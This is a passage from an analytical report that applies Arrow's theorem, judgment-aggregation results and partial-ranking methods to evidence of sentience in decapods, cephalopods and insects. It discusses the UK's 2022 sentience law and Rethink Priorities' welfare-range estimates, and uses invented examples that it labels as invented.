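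The review's grades pass this test if one reads them as Birch and colleagues define them, as confidence that an animal meets a criterion. "High" always means that the reviewers are convinced but see some room for doubt, though their reasons can be very different. They have high confidence that octopuses value anaesthetics because of one direct experiment. They also have high confidence that crabs have nociceptors, although the two studies that looked for them electrically, both in crayfish, were inconclusive. For crabs, they relied on genes for the relevant receptors, on nociceptors in insects and other animals, and on behaviour. A reader can still reasonably take the two grades to express a similar degree of conviction.

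The grades fail the test if one reads them as the weight of evidence for sentience. Birch and colleagues warn that an animal without sentience could easily have nociceptors, so criterion 1 can only be a small part of the case. High confidence in criterion 1 therefore supports sentience much less than high confidence in criterion 8.

Some invented figures show how large the gap could be. Suppose 99 per cent of sentient animals and 90 per cent of non-sentient ones have nociceptors, while 50 per cent of sentient animals and 5 per cent of non-sentient ones value painkillers when injured. Being certain that an animal has nociceptors then gives a likelihood ratio of 99 ÷ 90 = 1.1, which is almost no evidence of sentience.

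Now suppose a flawed experiment suggests that the animal values painkillers, and this result is three times as probable if the animal values them as if it does not. The likelihood ratio is (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) = 2.0 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. Doubtful evidence that the animal meets criterion 8 would therefore support sentience more strongly than certainty that it meets criterion 1, although the review's method would give the doubtful evidence a lower grade and might not count it at all.

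Counting has the same weakness, even though it needs no common scale to meet Arrow's conditions. Giving each criterion one point is a judgement about weight, even if no one makes it explicitly. Birch and colleagues considered numerical weights but rejected them because the numbers would be partly arbitrary. Equal points are also numerical weights, however, and the reviewers' own comments on criteria 1 and 8 are a reason not to weight all the criteria equally.

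Other researchers have questioned the weights too. In *Pros and cons of a framework for evaluating potential pain in decapods*, Elwood (2022) credits the framework with helping legislators evaluate a complex issue, but argues that some of the criteria provide little evidence about pain. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), who wrote the review, replied to commentators in *Animal sentience research* and reported that most of them broadly supported the approach.

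An assessor could instead grade each finding by how strongly it supports sentience. The presence of nociceptors might then never count as more than "weak support", however certain it was, while a good experiment on criterion 8 could provide "strong support". Majority Judgment would need only the order of these grades, which assessors may find easier to agree on than numbers. But the middle grade is a poor summary of the evidence because it doesn't reflect how findings add up. If an animal had strong support from three criteria and weak support from five, its middle grade would be weak, even though the three strong findings might together make a convincing case.

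A common grade for support also assumes that all eight criteria bear on one question. Veit (2022) argues in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?* that such long lists of criteria should lead researchers to see sentience as having several dimensions. If he is right, a high grade for learning and a high grade for wound protection may be evidence of different capacities.

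## Yes-or-no verdicts in the UK sentience law of 2022

While the UK belonged to the European Union, an EU treaty required its government to consider animal welfare in areas such as farming and fisheries, "since animals are sentient beings". To replace this requirement after Brexit, the government introduced a bill in May 2021 that covered only vertebrates. Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) describe how the bill came to cover cephalopods and decapods too. Defra, the environment department, had commissioned the review by Birch and colleagues in 2020. The review appeared on 19 November 2021, the same date as the government's amendment adding these animals to the bill. The House of Lords accepted the amendment on 6 December, and the bill became law in April 2022.

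The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act* (2022) sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has shown "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals. A minister must respond to each report within three months. The Act doesn't ban any treatment of a crab or an octopus. Crump, Browning and colleagues pointed out in *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* that the main welfare law, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, still protected only vertebrates.

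The Act does not define sentience or set criteria for it. It lists the animals it covers: non-human vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament agree. UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2022) mentions a proposal to make these additions depend on scientific evidence, but the final text does not require this.

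Lord Benyon, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, told the House that the government accepted the "strong evidence" of sentience in both groups (Hansard 2021). On the review's scale, the evidence was strong or better only for octopuses and true crabs. Sentience was unknown for nautiluses and penaeid shrimps.

Birch and colleagues had considered recommending a shorter list, but decided against protecting octopuses alone because the evidence for true crabs was not much weaker. Protecting only octopuses and true crabs would have left out hermit crabs and lobsters, and the reviewers thought the weaker evidence for those animals probably reflected which species scientists had chosen to study. Such a law would also have confused people, since few know the different groups of decapods. Following Swiss law, which covers decapods that mainly walk but not those that mainly swim, would have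 excluded caridean shrimps, for which the evidence is as strong as for spiny lobsters. The reviewers' main precedent was the law on vertebrates, which protects all mammals even though much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats.

### Ties between unequal animals

Arrow's conditions apply to the Act if its list is read as a two-tier ranking, which is this report's own interpretation. Octopuses have a higher grade than both nautiluses and penaeid shrimps on all eight of the review's criteria. Weak Pareto therefore requires octopuses to rank strictly above both, but the Act puts all three in the upper tier.

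This does no harm if nobody uses the list as a ranking. Two animals can both count as sentient even when the evidence for one is much stronger, just as two students can both pass an exam with different marks. A yes-or-no verdict needs to meet only a weaker condition, that if one animal is included, any animal that does better on every criterion is included too. The Act can't breach this condition among the ten groups in the review, because it includes them all.

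The committee may still need a ranking. Benyon expected it to produce six to eight reports a year and to concentrate on the policies that matter most for animals. If it had time to examine only one of two similar policies, one on octopuses and the other on penaeid shrimps, the stronger evidence of sentience in octopuses would be a reason to choose the first. The Act's list doesn't include the strength of the evidence, so the committee would have to go back to the review.

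The law comes closer to satisfying independence if it judges each animal alone, for example by including any animal that meets at least three criteria, because discoveries about a third animal then can't change how two others compare. Like the review's overall grades, such a rule still breaks Arrow's exact condition, because new findings can change whether an animal qualifies without changing how any criterion ranks the animals.

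Parliament did not judge each kind of animal separately. The law covers penaeid shrimps because of what scientists know about other decapods. If research on crabs and lobsters had found little evidence of sentience, the law would probably exclude penaeid shrimps, even with the same evidence about the shrimps themselves.

Whole-group verdicts can also breach the weaker condition. Crump and colleagues consider gastropods, the molluscs that include snails, serious candidates for sentience. Suppose new research gave snails a higher grade than penaeid shrimps on all eight criteria. The law would still cover the shrimps but not the snails until ministers and Parliament acted.

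One could defend this result by treating evidence from close relatives as a ninth criterion. Shrimps would score higher than snails on that criterion, and a discovery about crabs would count as evidence about shrimps. The review's grading scheme already counts kinship with better-studied animals as a reason to protect animals that meet three or four criteria. But someone has to decide how close a relative must be. Snails and octopuses are both molluscs, and the Act treats that relationship as too distant.

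### When experts agree on the verdict but not the reasons

There are only two possible verdicts for a single animal, sentient or not sentient, so Arrow's theorem does not apply and a panel of experts can decide by majority vote. A different problem appears when the experts also judge the criteria behind the verdict. Suppose three experts assess a snail, having agreed to call it sentient if it meets at least two of three criteria. The table shows their judgements, which are invented for this example.

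| | Learning | Wound protection | Trade-offs | Sentient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 3 | No | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Two of the three experts conclude that the snail is sentient. Yet learning is the only criterion that most of them think it meets, so by the panel's rule the answer should be no. Each expert's verdict follows from their view of the criteria, so none of them has reasoned badly.

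Legal scholars know this as the doctrinal paradox. In a 1986 example from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant is liable if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, a second accepts only that the contract forbade the action, and a third accepts only that the defendant did it. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Poisson described a similar problem in 1837.

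### List and Pettit's theorem

A better voting method might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no method solves the problem in general. Their theorem covers any panel of two or more people who judge two separate statements and a compound of them, such as "both are true". No rule for combining their judgements meets all four of these conditions:

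- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of judgements, as long as each member answers every question and is consistent.
- Collective rationality: the panel's judgements also answer every question and are consistent.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: whether the panel accepts a statement depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every statement.

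The snail example gives a short proof for the two-out-of-three rule, worked out here. Exactly two experts accept each of these statements: the snail is sentient, it fails on wound protection, and it fails on trade-offs. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the panel must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it breaks its rule by calling the snail sentient when the snail meets at most one criterion. If it rejects them, it breaks the rule by calling the snail non-sentient when the snail meets two.

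The proof extends to any larger odd number of experts. The extra experts can be added in pairs, one who thinks the snail meets every criterion and one who thinks it meets none, so that each pair gives all three statements one more supporter. With an even number of experts, "snails learn" and "snails do not learn" might have equal support, and the rule could not then accept just one of them.

These conditions resemble Arrow's. Universal domain corresponds to unrestricted domain, and collective rationality to the demand for a proper ranking. Systematicity is stronger than independence, because the rule must also treat all statements alike, and anonymity is stronger than non-dictatorship. List and Pettit (2004) compared their theorem with earlier results about preferences. A ranking can be written as a set of yes-or-no judgements, such as "the evidence is stronger for the snail than for the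 beetle". A majority cycle is then a set of majority judgements that cannot all be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a later theorem, by Dietrich and List and by Dokow and Holzman, that includes Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties as a special case. This theorem weakens systematicity to independence and anonymity to non-dictatorship, and adds the condition that the panel must adopt its members' judgements when they are all identical. The impossibility holds when the statements are connected closely enough. In particular, a chain of implications must lead from any statement to any other, with extra assumptions allowed along the way.

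The following steps, worked out for this report, show that the two-out-of-three rule has such chains. If the snail learns but is not sentient, it does not protect its wounds. If it does not protect its wounds but is sentient, it makes trade-offs. If it makes trade-offs but is not sentient, it does not learn. Similar steps connect the remaining statements. A group of experts that always prevails on one statement can therefore extend its power to the others, much as a decisive group does in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

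A law that required an animal to meet every criterion would avoid this stronger impossibility. The panel could accept a criterion, or the verdict, only if all the experts did, and otherwise reject it. Its answers would always be consistent, because the experts all accept the verdict exactly when they all accept every criterion. But a single sceptic could keep an animal out. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the panel's answers can be inconsistent even with this method. If each expert accepted a different pair of criteria, all three would call the snail sentient, so the panel would too, but it would reject every criterion because none had unanimous support.

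Restricting the domain can also remove the conflict. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) showed that the conflict disappears if the experts can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of experts, the majority's answers are then those of the expert in the middle. This would happen if experts differed only in how strict they were, so that a stricter expert never accepted a criterion that a more lenient one rejected. The three experts in the table cannot be arranged in such a line, because each is alone on at least one question and would have to stand at one of its two ends. A real panel could easily fail to meet the condition too, since an anatomist and a specialist in behaviour may be strict about different criteria.

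A panel could also accept only statements that more than two-thirds of its members support. For the two-out-of-three rule, this guarantees that the accepted statements are consistent. But in the example, no statement has the support of more than two of the three members, so the panel would accept nothing. A legislature can't leave the question open as a research group can, because its law must either include snails or exclude them.

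### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

If the panel has to give an answer, it can vote on each criterion and work out the verdict from the results, or vote on the verdict directly. Voting on the criteria gives the panel reasons it can publish. A fishing company could see which criteria crabs had met, and if a study failed to replicate, the panel would know which vote to reconsider.

Voting on the criteria can also be slightly more accurate. Suppose the snail meets exactly two of the three criteria, and meeting two guarantees sentience. Suppose also that each expert judges each criterion correctly 70 per cent of the time, with all errors independent. On these invented figures, voting on the criteria gives the right verdict 69 per cent of the time and voting on the verdict 67 per cent. If the snail meets all three criteria, both methods are right 88 per cent of the time. The small difference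 matters even less because experts who rely on the same studies tend to make the same mistakes.

The main argument for voting on the verdict is that voting on each criterion can produce a result that every expert rejects. Suppose three experts use the review's eight criteria, of which an animal must meet three for "substantial evidence". One expert accepts criteria 1, 2 and 3, another accepts 4, 5 and 6, and the third accepts 1, 7 and 8. All three find substantial evidence of sentience. But only criterion 1 has a majority, so a vote on the criteria puts the animal in the lowest category. This result is not obviously wrong, since each of the other seven criteria has two experts against it. Still, it would be strange for a panel to announce a conclusion that none of its members believes.

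A vote on the verdict also lets experts use knowledge that the criteria leave out, which is valuable if the criteria are only a rule of thumb, as Birch and colleagues said theirs were. It also gives experts who care only about the verdict no reason to misreport their views. In the snail example, a vote on the criteria leads to a no, but if Expert 1 wanted a yes, they could pretend to believe that snails make trade-offs. Learning and trade-offs would then both have majorities, and the panel would call the snail sentient.

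Compromise methods do not settle this example. A panel could vote on one question at a time and let earlier answers constrain later ones. If it votes on the verdict first, it finds the snail sentient and must later accept a second criterion against the majority's judgement. If it votes on the criteria first, it finds the snail not sentient. Another method picks the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with the experts' own. Three sets tie with five disagreements each, and two include the verdict that the snail is sentient.

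A panel with clearly defined criteria has good reason to vote on the criteria, because it can then explain its verdict to the people the law affects. It could also vote on the verdict directly and publish both results. If the results conflict, readers would learn that the experts disagree about the reasons, which they could not tell from a single result.

### Whether to combine experts or criteria first

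The conflict remains when grades replace yes-or-no answers. Boyer-Kassem showed this for Majority Judgment, which compares median grades. In his example, three scientists grade two theories as good or fair on three criteria. The table shows the criteria on which each scientist grades each theory as good.

| | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | None |
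| Theory B | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose each scientist first takes the middle of their own three grades. Theory A then gets good, good and fair from the three scientists, so its final grade is good. Theory B gets good, fair and fair, so its final grade is fair. Now suppose the community first takes the middle grade on each criterion. Theory A then gets good, fair and fair on the three criteria, while Theory B gets good, good and fair. Theory A's final grade is now fair and Theory B's is good, so the ranking reverses. Theory A has the same pattern as the snail, because the middle of three grades is good exactly when at least two of them are good.

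Boyer-Kassem recommends that each scientist normally combine the criteria first, because the scientists then do not have to agree on what a criterion such as simplicity means. Combining the scientists' grades on each criterion makes sense only if they share explicit definitions, as reviewers for a funding agency usually do. When scientists share definitions, the community can give reasons for its choice.

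Birch and colleagues were a real panel that can be compared with these methods. The five authors included a philosopher, an animal welfare scientist and a specialist in the minds of cephalopods. They published one joint confidence level for each group of animals on each criterion and then applied the cut-offs, so they combined the experts' judgements before combining the criteria. This order suits a review that defines its criteria explicitly. The authors may have resolved their disagreements through discussion, in which case the order would have made no difference. But they did not publish their individual grades, so nobody else can check whether it did. A check would require 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 grades, one from each author on each criterion for each group. The most useful grades would be those for animals at a cut-off, such as true crabs, which meet exactly five criteria, the minimum for "strong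 evidence".

The House of Lords accepted the amendment without a formal vote, and peers had to agree only on the verdict, not on the reasons for it. Benyon and the opposition's Baroness Hayman both relied on the review, but Hayman also mentioned that Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand had taken a similar approach. A peer who doubted some of the review's criteria could still have supported the amendment because of those countries' example.

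## Missing evidence and partial rankings in the 2022 review of insect pain

The UK's sentience law covers octopuses and crabs but no insects. In the year it passed, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the same eight criteria to six orders of insects. (An order is a large group of related species, such as the beetles.) They kept the framework almost unchanged so that readers could compare the results with those for crabs, as Barrett, Chittka and colleagues explain in a summary by five of the review's authors. Another summary from the team, *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*, gives the number of criteria that adults of each order meet:

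| Adult insects | Criteria met | Evidence of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong |
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Bees, wasps, ants and sawflies | 4 | Substantial |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 | Substantial |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 | Substantial |
| Beetles | 2 | Some |

True crabs, which the law already covers, met five criteria, so on this scale the evidence is stronger for cockroaches and flies than for crabs.

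The reviewers assessed six insect orders against eight criteria, and the insects meet the criterion in 24 of the 48 combinations. The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, so the other 24 combinations are gaps, where the evidence is missing, flawed or too thin for a confident verdict. The gaps are larger for young insects, although young cockroaches and flies and the oldest caterpillars still meet three or four criteria. Most of the data for each order come from only one or two species, so even a "yes" often depends on those few.

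The largest gap is in criterion 8, which requires that injured animals value painkillers. No insect order meets it, and researchers have barely tested it. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, discuss an experiment in which injured honeybees took no more morphine than uninjured ones. They don't count this as failing the criterion, because insects lack the opioid receptors that detect morphine, and because the experimenters offered the morphine and the ordinary food at the same time, so a bee might not have connected the drug's later effects with the right feeder.

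The review's table can also mislead readers about what a high grade means. Its colours run from dark green for very high confidence to white for very low, with hatching where there is no research (Barrett 2023, *Insect Sentience*). When a reader of the summary by Barrett and colleagues asked how rocks would look in such a table, Barrett answered that well-studied rocks would get a full row of green, because the grades measure confidence in a verdict, whether yes or no, although for insects green always happened to mean yes.

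### Gaps filled since 2022

In 2024, *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reported that bumblebees protect themselves after harmful stimulation in a way that requires the brain. Bees therefore meet a fifth criterion, which moves their order, Hymenoptera, from "substantial" to "strong" evidence.

In 2026, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reported evidence that crickets meet the same criterion. Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues touched one antenna of each cricket with a hot or unheated probe, or left it alone. The hot probe was at 65 °C, enough to activate the cricket's nociceptors without lasting damage. According to ScienceAlert, crickets were twice as likely to groom after the hot probe, and they concentrated on the heated antenna for several minutes. White's team now counts five criteria for crickets, because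 it regards four as already met. The 2022 review used a stricter count and found three for the order, so the new result brings that total to four.

Other findings add evidence without changing any count. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) amputated the end of one leg from some black garden ants. Four days later, these ants sped up on a warming plate at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so only at 38 °C. Such lasting sensitivity is a sign of chronic pain in mammals, but it is not one of the eight criteria. In *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent ‘sphinx’ state*, Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues (2025) found that hornworm caterpillars respond less to harm while they hold a curled posture, and that they need their brain to enter this state. This is relevant to criterion 4, which concerns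 chemicals that change an animal's response to harm, but researchers would still need to identify the chemicals.

### How gaps bring cycles back

When every entry in a table is yes or no, majority voting ranks animals by the number of criteria they meet and can't produce a cycle. Gaps remove that guarantee, as this invented example shows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Met | Not met | Unknown |
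| Criterion 2 | Unknown | Met | Not met |
| Criterion 3 | Not met | Unknown | Met |

Suppose a criterion counts in comparing a pair only when both results are known. Criterion 1 puts A above B, criterion 2 puts B above C, and criterion 3 puts C above A. Only one criterion counts for each pair, so the combined result is a cycle.

An assessor could instead treat "unknown" as a middle level, since an untested animal has a better claim than one that failed the test. Each criterion then ranks all three candidates. B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by two criteria to one, which is still a cycle, but in the opposite direction. With three levels, a criterion can produce any of the 13 possible rankings of three animals, and Arrow's theorem applies in full.

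Both cycles come from the gaps alone. There are eight ways to fill the three unknown entries, and none of them gives a cycle.

The review's scoring avoids cycles by giving no point for either an unknown result or a failure. A, B and C then tie with one point each. In real tables, this method favours heavily studied animals. Crump and colleagues note that flies and cockroaches, which have the highest scores, both include well-studied laboratory species. Beetles have the lowest score and very few relevant studies. The bumblebee and cricket experiments raised two orders' scores although the insects had not changed.

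Millipedes are a more extreme case. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* found no studies supporting any of its six behavioural criteria in millipedes. A count of behavioural criteria would give a millipede zero, the same as a sponge, which has no nerve cells.

Dividing the number of criteria met by the number with a clear result has the opposite fault, because it ignores how many criteria lack a clear result. All six insect orders would score 100 per cent, and so would an animal that had been tested on only one criterion and met it.

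### Ranking only some pairs

An assessor who doesn't want to guess the missing results can leave some pairs unranked. The most cautious rule puts A above B only if at least one criterion favours A and none favours B. But if unknown results don't count as disagreement, the invented table produces a cycle again, because only one criterion can compare each pair and no other contradicts it. The rule is safe only if A would still rank above B whatever the missing results turned out to be.

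This safe version cannot rank any of the 15 pairs formed by the six insect orders. (This calculation and those below are this report's own.) To rank flies above beetles, an assessor would need a criterion that flies meet and beetles fail, but no insect order is known to fail any criterion. Flies meet at least six criteria and beetles at least two, but either might turn out to meet all eight. The review can still support protecting flies, because flies can be assessed without comparing them with beetles.

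The assessor can compare more insect orders by asking which has the stronger evidence so far. In this comparison, a criterion that an order meets counts for more than one with missing evidence. The next table covers the four orders with the most evidence and includes the new results for bees and crickets.

| Criterion | Cockroaches | Flies | Bees | Crickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Met | Met | Met | Met |
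| 2. Integrative brain regions | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Pathways between them | Met | Met | Gap | Gap |
| 4. Effects of painkillers | Met | Met | Gap | Met |
| 5. Trade-offs | Gap | Met | Met | Gap |
| 6. Self-protection | Met | Gap | Met | Met |
| 7. Learning | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 8. Valuing painkillers | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Cockroaches rank above crickets because they meet every criterion that crickets meet, plus criterion 3. The rule does not rank any of the other five pairs. For example, flies do better than bees on criteria 3 and 4 but worse on criterion 6.

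More research can make a partial ranking less complete. Before the bumblebee and cricket experiments, the rule would have ranked three of the six pairs, with flies above bees and both flies and cockroaches above crickets. The experiments showed self-protection in bees and crickets. That evidence is still missing for flies, so the rule can no longer rank flies against either insect.

The one remaining ranking depends entirely on criterion 3. Barrett considers this one of the few gaps where further research is likely to find that insects meet the criterion, because the reviewers found the pathways it requires on both sides of a major split in the insect family tree. If crickets also have these pathways, they tie with cockroaches.

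Insects can also be compared with the animals in the 2021 review. If one accepts the count by White's team, crickets now meet exactly the same five criteria as true crabs. Cockroaches rank above both, and octopuses rank above cockroaches. A government that protects true crabs because they meet these five criteria would need another reason to leave out crickets, such as lower confidence in the cricket studies or the cost of regulating cricket farms.

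### Criteria with vetoes

If a ranking can leave some pairs unranked, Arrow's conclusion that one criterion must be a dictator no longer follows. But the economist John Weymark proved in 1984 that the alternative to a dictator is only a little less restrictive. His theorem covers rules that accept every profile and meet weak Pareto and independence. Their rankings can leave pairs unranked, but if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C.

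Under any such rule, there is a fixed group of criteria that can determine the overall ranking. If every criterion in the group puts A above B, the overall ranking does too. If even one does, the overall ranking cannot put B above A or level with it, so each criterion in the group has a veto. If the group contains only one criterion, that criterion is a dictator.

The proof can start from the decisive groups in the proof of Arrow's theorem. A group that prevails against united opposition on one pair is still decisive on every pair, because that step never needed complete rankings. The step that splits a decisive group did need them. In its place, one can show that the overlap of two decisive groups is also decisive. Let the criteria rank three options as follows:

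- criteria in both groups: A, B, C
- criteria only in the first group: C, A, B
- criteria only in the second group: B, C, A
- all other criteria: C, B, A

The first group puts A above B and the second puts B above C, so A ranks above C overall. Only the criteria in both groups rank A above C, so the overlap is decisive. If the overlap were empty, every criterion would put C above A, and weak Pareto would require C to rank above A overall. Since the number of criteria is finite, one smallest decisive group lies inside all the others.

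To see why each member has a veto, suppose wound-tending belongs to this smallest group and ranks A above B, but the overall ranking puts B above A or level with it. By independence, a third option, C, can take any position without affecting the overall order of A and B. Let wound-tending rank C between A and B, and let every other criterion rank C last. A ranks above C overall by weak Pareto, so B does too. The overall ranking therefore agrees with the other criteria against wound-tending, which makes them a decisive group. But every decisive group contains wound-tending, so this is impossible.

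Weymark's theorem applies to tables that mix passes, failures and gaps, because each criterion then has three levels. An assessor who treats all eight criteria alike must therefore give each one a veto. The resulting ranking is cautious but leaves many pairs unranked, especially when the criteria measure different things.

Giving vetoes to fewer criteria settles more pairs. Barrett says that many philosophers and scientists consider criteria 2, 3 and 5 especially important. Suppose only these three had vetoes, and one order ranked above another whenever it did better on at least one of the three and worse on none. This would settle five of the six pairs in the table, with flies first, crickets last, and cockroaches and bees unranked against each other. But the bumblebee experiment on self-protection and any discovery about learning or painkillers would then have no effect on the ranking,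 and few assessors could justify ignoring so much evidence.

### What an assessor can rationally conclude

Okasha's argument about scientific theories assumed that a rational method should produce a complete ranking. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, replies that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion and fits with Kuhn's view. Further assumptions about which theories are possible can make those requirements more specific.

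A modest requirement in this spirit would be never to choose an option when another does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose a government can write welfare standards for only one of the four insect orders and cares only about the strength of the evidence so far. It should not choose crickets, because the evidence for cockroaches is stronger. It could rationally choose cockroaches, flies or bees, and another government could choose differently without either being mistaken.

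Additional assumptions can widen the choice. If the government assumes that all insects have the nerve pathways in criterion 3, crickets tie with cockroaches and become an acceptable choice too.

Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, object to a different part of Okasha's argument. They say it treats rationality as all or nothing, whereas a way of choosing theories can be rational to different degrees, and rational enough without meeting every condition. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* (2017), a companion article, argues that the threat disappears if one takes seriously the subjective role Kuhn gave to individual scientists.

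On this approach, an assessor could publish a complete ranking by number of criteria met, as long as its faults were small enough. Cockroaches and flies would share first place with six, and bees and crickets would share third with five. The assessor would also need to say how far to trust the ranking. One possible measure, suggested here, is how often the ranking stays the same when the gaps in the evidence are filled. Flies have two gaps and bees have three, and each gap could turn out to be a criterion met or not met, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes. Flies stay ahead of bees in 16 of these, tie with them in 10 and fall behind in 6.

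With the 2022 data, when bees had four gaps, flies would have stayed ahead in 42 of 64 outcomes. The bumblebee experiment reduced that share from about two-thirds to a half. A half might be enough for choosing which order to study first, since a mistake would do little harm, but it would be a weak reason to protect flies and leave out bees. The calculation also gives every outcome the same weight, although some gaps are more likely than others to turn out as "met". An assessor who could estimate those probabilities could use them to weight the outcomes.

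## Numerical scores in Rethink Priorities' estimates for animals

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, has estimated how likely various animals are to be sentient and how intensely they can feel. Fischer's *New Open Access Book* dates the project from May 2021 to February 2023. The estimates are intended for people who have to make decisions long before the science is complete, such as a charity with only enough money to help either hens or shrimps. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. The people who compiled it included fish researchers, entomologists and psychologists who specialise in birds and cephalopods.

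Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so numerical scores may offer a way around it. The economist Amartya Sen worked out which kinds of score contain enough information to avoid the theorem's result, and Okasha applied Sen's work to scientific theories. Whether Rethink Priorities' scores contain enough information depends on how they were produced.

### From verbal judgements to probabilities

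Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains the calculation. Reviewers judged whether each of 18 kinds of animal has each trait on a list, such as learning to avoid a taste or finding its way through unfamiliar areas. Each verbal judgement stood for a range of probabilities:

| Judgement | Probability that the animal has the trait |
|---|---|
| Likely yes | 0.75 to 1 |
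| Lean yes | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Lean no | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Likely no | 0 to 0.25 |
| Unknown | 0 |

A computer program then ran 10,000 simulations of each animal. For each trait, it picked a probability at random from the trait's range and used that probability to determine whether the animal had the trait in that simulation. It then added up the traits, counting those that the team was confident matter for sentience five times as much as the others.

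Humans do some of these things without awareness, so a trait is better evidence of sentience if unconscious human processes lack it. The program calculated a second total for those processes. It used the ratio of the animal's total to this second total, raised to the power 1/4, to adjust a starting probability of sentience. The probability stays the same if the totals are equal and rises by a factor of about 1.19 if the animal's total is twice as high. Duffy calls the exponent "somewhat arbitrary" and says 1/2 or 1/6 would have been equally justified.

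The starting probabilities came from estimates that three researchers published in 2019. Those estimates omitted five of the animals, so Duffy used the figures for similar animals. Carp and salmon, for example, started with the figures for crabs.

Duffy ran five versions with different sets of traits and chose the one that includes only the traits the team was confident about. The factor of five should make no difference in this version, because it applies to every trait. The table shows some of the results.

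| Animal | Median at the start | Median after counting traits | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.864 | 0.973 | 0.737 to 0.99 |
| Chickens | 0.822 | 0.904 | 0.629 to 0.99 |
| Octopuses | 0.729 | 0.775 | 0.439 to 0.99 |
| Bees | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.038 to 0.905 |
| Salmon | 0.311 | 0.327 | 0.078 to 0.909 |
| Crabs | 0.311 | 0.308 | 0.078 to 0.85 |
| Ants | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.032 to 0.58 |
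| Black soldier flies | 0.325 | 0.218 | 0.079 to 0.574 |
| Cockroaches | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.018 to 0.57 |

The traits made little difference for many animals. For crabs, they lowered the median from 0.311 to 0.308. The final order of the 18 animals is close to the initial one, except that some animals that started almost level changed places and black soldier flies fell from sixth to twelfth. Cockroaches met more of the eight criteria than true crabs in the reviews of 2021 and 2022, but they rank well below crabs here. Most of that gap was already in the 2019 estimates.

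The order can also depend on whether one uses the median or the mean of the simulation results. Spiders rank above cockroaches by the median (0.208 against 0.184) but below them by the mean (0.257 against 0.265).

The width of the ranges in the first table has no effect, although the ranges seem to express uncertainty about each trait. If the program picks a probability evenly between 0.75 and 1 and uses it once, the animal has the trait in 87.5 per cent of simulations, the same as if the program had used 0.875 every time. The four judgements therefore count as 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125 of a trait. "Unknown" counts as zero, which is less than "likely no", so if nobody had looked for a trait in ants, a study showing that ants probably lack it would raise their score. Duffy acknowledges that giving unknown traits no weight puts less-studied animals at a disadvantage.

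### Welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities also estimated each animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst the animal can feel. The organization again added up traits, this time ones that might indicate how intense feelings can be, and divided each animal's score by the human score. It assumed humans have every trait on the list.

Nobody knows how the number of traits relates to intensity, so the team used eight models and gave them equal weight. An animal with half the human total has a welfare range of 0.5 if the model uses the total unchanged and 0.125 if it cubes the total, as one of the eight does. Both formulas rank the animals in the same order when applied to the same totals, and the list of traits is not enough to determine which formula gives the right distances between them. A ninth model uses only the number of neurons.

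The last step was to multiply by the probability of sentience. On a scale where humans are 1, Rethink Priorities published median welfare ranges of 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.213 for octopuses, 0.071 for bees, 0.056 for salmon and 0.023 for crabs. The team found it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but it let the result stand because it knew of no non-arbitrary way to change it. It also pointed out that the plausible values overlap heavily, running from 0 to 0.461 for bees and from 0 to 0.513 for salmon.

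The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), presents its results as "tentative" and as a proof of concept. Fischer, who edited it, says the basic method is the same as before, but some of the numbers changed. The mean estimate rose from 0.19 to 0.27 for shrimps and fell from 0.35 to 0.27 for octopuses. Octopuses had ranked slightly above chickens by this measure, but chickens are now well ahead at 0.40.

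### Which scales escape the theorem

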